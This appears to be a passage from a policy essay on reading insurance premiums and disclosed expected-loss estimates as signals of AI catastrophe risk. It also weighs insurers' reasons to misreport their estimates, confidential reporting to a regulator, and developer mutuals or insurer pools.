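Relative prices can still be useful. If a developer tightens its security and its premium falls from 1.5 times its rivals' to 1.1 times, insurers have probably concluded that the change mattered, and the state of the market can't easily explain the drop. Such price changes would give developers a reason to be careful and show outsiders which precautions insurers value.

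Comparing AI users with customers whose risk insurers already know may also give an absolute figure for expected claims. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 a year for cyber cover without AI agents and $130,000 with them. If claims on ordinary cyber policies run at half of premiums, the company's expected claims are about $50,000 without the agents, and at the same ratio the agents add $15,000. Insurers probably charge more per dollar of expected claims for the unfamiliar risk, so $15,000 is more likely to be too high than too low. This method works only for everyday harms, because no customer has a known expected loss from a catastrophic AI failure.

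### Asking insurers for their own estimate

An insurer that uses a model to set its price has already calculated an expected loss. If it published that figure next to the premium, readers could work out the ratio of premium to expected loss instead of guessing it.

Catastrophe bond investors already get this figure, and ordinary insurers disclose more than they once did. Mildenhall lists what American insurers report to regulators, rating agencies and investors, including their probable maximum loss from catastrophes, their reinsurance arrangements and their rate changes. He gives this disclosure as one reason prices had become steadier. Requiring insurers to report their expected loss on AI cover would extend existing practice.

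However, sellers may not use the published estimate. According to a note on Froot's slide, the expected losses come from standard market models and are "not NCL estimates", so private estimates evidently existed but were left off. If sellers price from private estimates, dividing the premium by the standard model's expected loss gives a multiple that reflects both their charge for capital and their disagreement with the model.

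Insurers also have reasons to misreport their loss forecasts. As in liability insurance, an insurer that sells cover too cheaply has a reason to report a low forecast, while one that charges a very high multiple has a reason to report a high one. Browne and colleagues mention consumer advocates who treat large reserves as proof that premiums are excessive, and an insurer could answer such critics by reporting a high expected loss.

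These two motives push the reported multiple towards a moderate level. Suppose the true expected loss is 2% in both hard and soft markets. If the premium in a hard market is 10%, the true multiple is 5, but the insurer can show 2.9 by reporting an expected loss of 3.5%. If the premium in a soft market is 3%, the true multiple is 1.5, but the insurer can show 2.5 by reporting 1.2%. The risk would then seem to have nearly tripled between the soft market and the hard one, when capital had more than tripled the price and the risk had not changed. Disclosure was meant to prevent this mistake.

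Claims would eventually expose a false report in car insurance, but they can't do so for rare disasters. If insurers sold 100 yearly contracts, each with an expected loss of 2% of its limit, and every claim was for the full limit, there would be a 13% chance of no claims. If the expected loss were really 1%, the chance would be 37%. A record without claims would fit either figure, and it would be even weaker evidence if one failure could trigger many contracts at once.

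Other arrangements might encourage honest answers. Insurers could send their estimates in confidence to a regulator or a statistical agency that published only the average and the range. This would protect their commercial secrets and give them much less reason to defend their own prices. The agency could collect estimates from insurers that bid and lost as well as from the winner, who is likely to be the most optimistic. A regulator should not use the figures to set each insurer's required capital, since that would reward low estimates.

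It would also help to compare reported multiples with those in other markets. Suppose AI insurers claimed a multiple of 2 in a year when hurricane bonds with a similar chance of loss paid investors a multiple of 4. Either the insurers were underpricing a risk that is much harder to model, or their estimates of expected losses were too high. Insurers competing for customers may underprice, so the comparison alone can't show which explanation is right.

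The estimates could be honest and still wrong. Insurers have no accepted model of AI catastrophes, and if one modelling firm came to dominate, insurers' figures would agree without being independent. Mildenhall lists "Group-think that cat models are right" among the things that could upset the market, even though catastrophe models draw on data from a century of storms.

A disclosed expected loss is also weaker evidence than a premium in one respect, because an insurer loses money if it misprices a risk but loses nothing if the figure in its report is wrong. The premium reliably shows what the insurer will accept for bearing the risk, while the disclosed figure is the insurer's opinion of how that amount divides up. That figure is useful mostly for following one insurer over time, provided its reasons for shading the figure stay the same.

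### Buying from a mutual or a pool

Policymakers could try to change the market so that the price swings less, instead of correcting the price. Trout proposes a legal requirement that would lead to a single specialised insurer covering a few large developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which the developers would own together. Trout thinks this won't happen without government intervention, and would forbid a developer to insure only with a company it owns itself. The developer would in effect be paying the premium to itself, so outsiders could learn nothing about the risk from it.

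An AI mutual's premiums would be easier to interpret because its capital would be steady and could not move to hurricane bonds when those paid better. If the mutual's multiple stayed constant, a rise in premiums would reflect a change in its view of the risk, and outsiders could follow the trend without knowing the multiple. But a new mutual would start in a weaker position than the nuclear pool, which had the capital of many large insurers behind it.

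The AI bond's proposers thought five developers could together afford $50 million a year. At that rate, a mutual would need ten years without a claim to save enough for one $500 million loss, ignoring interest and expenses. In the meantime it would have to buy reinsurance, which would bring the capital effect back through reinsurance prices. If it reinsured 80% of its cover, an ordinary 36% rise in those prices from a soft market to a hard one would raise its costs by nearly 30%.

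The mutual's prices would also rise after an accident. Suppose the $500 million loss came in the third year, when the mutual had saved $150 million. The members would still owe $350 million. Repaying that over ten years would add $35 million to the yearly bill of $50 million, a 70% increase with no change in the risk. But the mutual could list the repayment separately on the bill, so outsiders could subtract it, while a commercial insurer has no reason to label its charge for scarce capital.

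Building a reserve in quiet years would avoid some of this, but Browne and colleagues argue that political pressure keeps insurers from saving much for catastrophes. Developers that had paid in for a decade without a claim would probably ask for refunds too, which would make the mutual's prices as hard to interpret as those of the nuclear mutuals.

The larger drawback of a monopoly insurer is the loss of competing estimates. If five insurers each estimate the logarithm of the risk with a standard error of 0.5, and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about 0.22. But insurers tend to make the same mistakes, as American liability insurers did in the early 1980s. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging reduces the error only to about 0.39, so a monopoly would lose less accuracy than if their errors were independent.

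A monopoly would also hide disagreement about the risk. If two insurers quote 4% and 12%, readers can tell that nobody knows the risk well, which a single price of 8% would conceal. However, a sole seller avoids the winner's curse.

Here a pool of insurers has an advantage over a mutual of developers. Each insurer could estimate the risk separately before the pool settled on a price, and the pool could publish the spread of those estimates. A mutual has to judge the systems of the companies that own it. Those companies would know more about the technology than any insurer, and since they pay for each other's accidents, they would have good reason to inspect one another. But they would all gain from a low premium that made their industry look safe.
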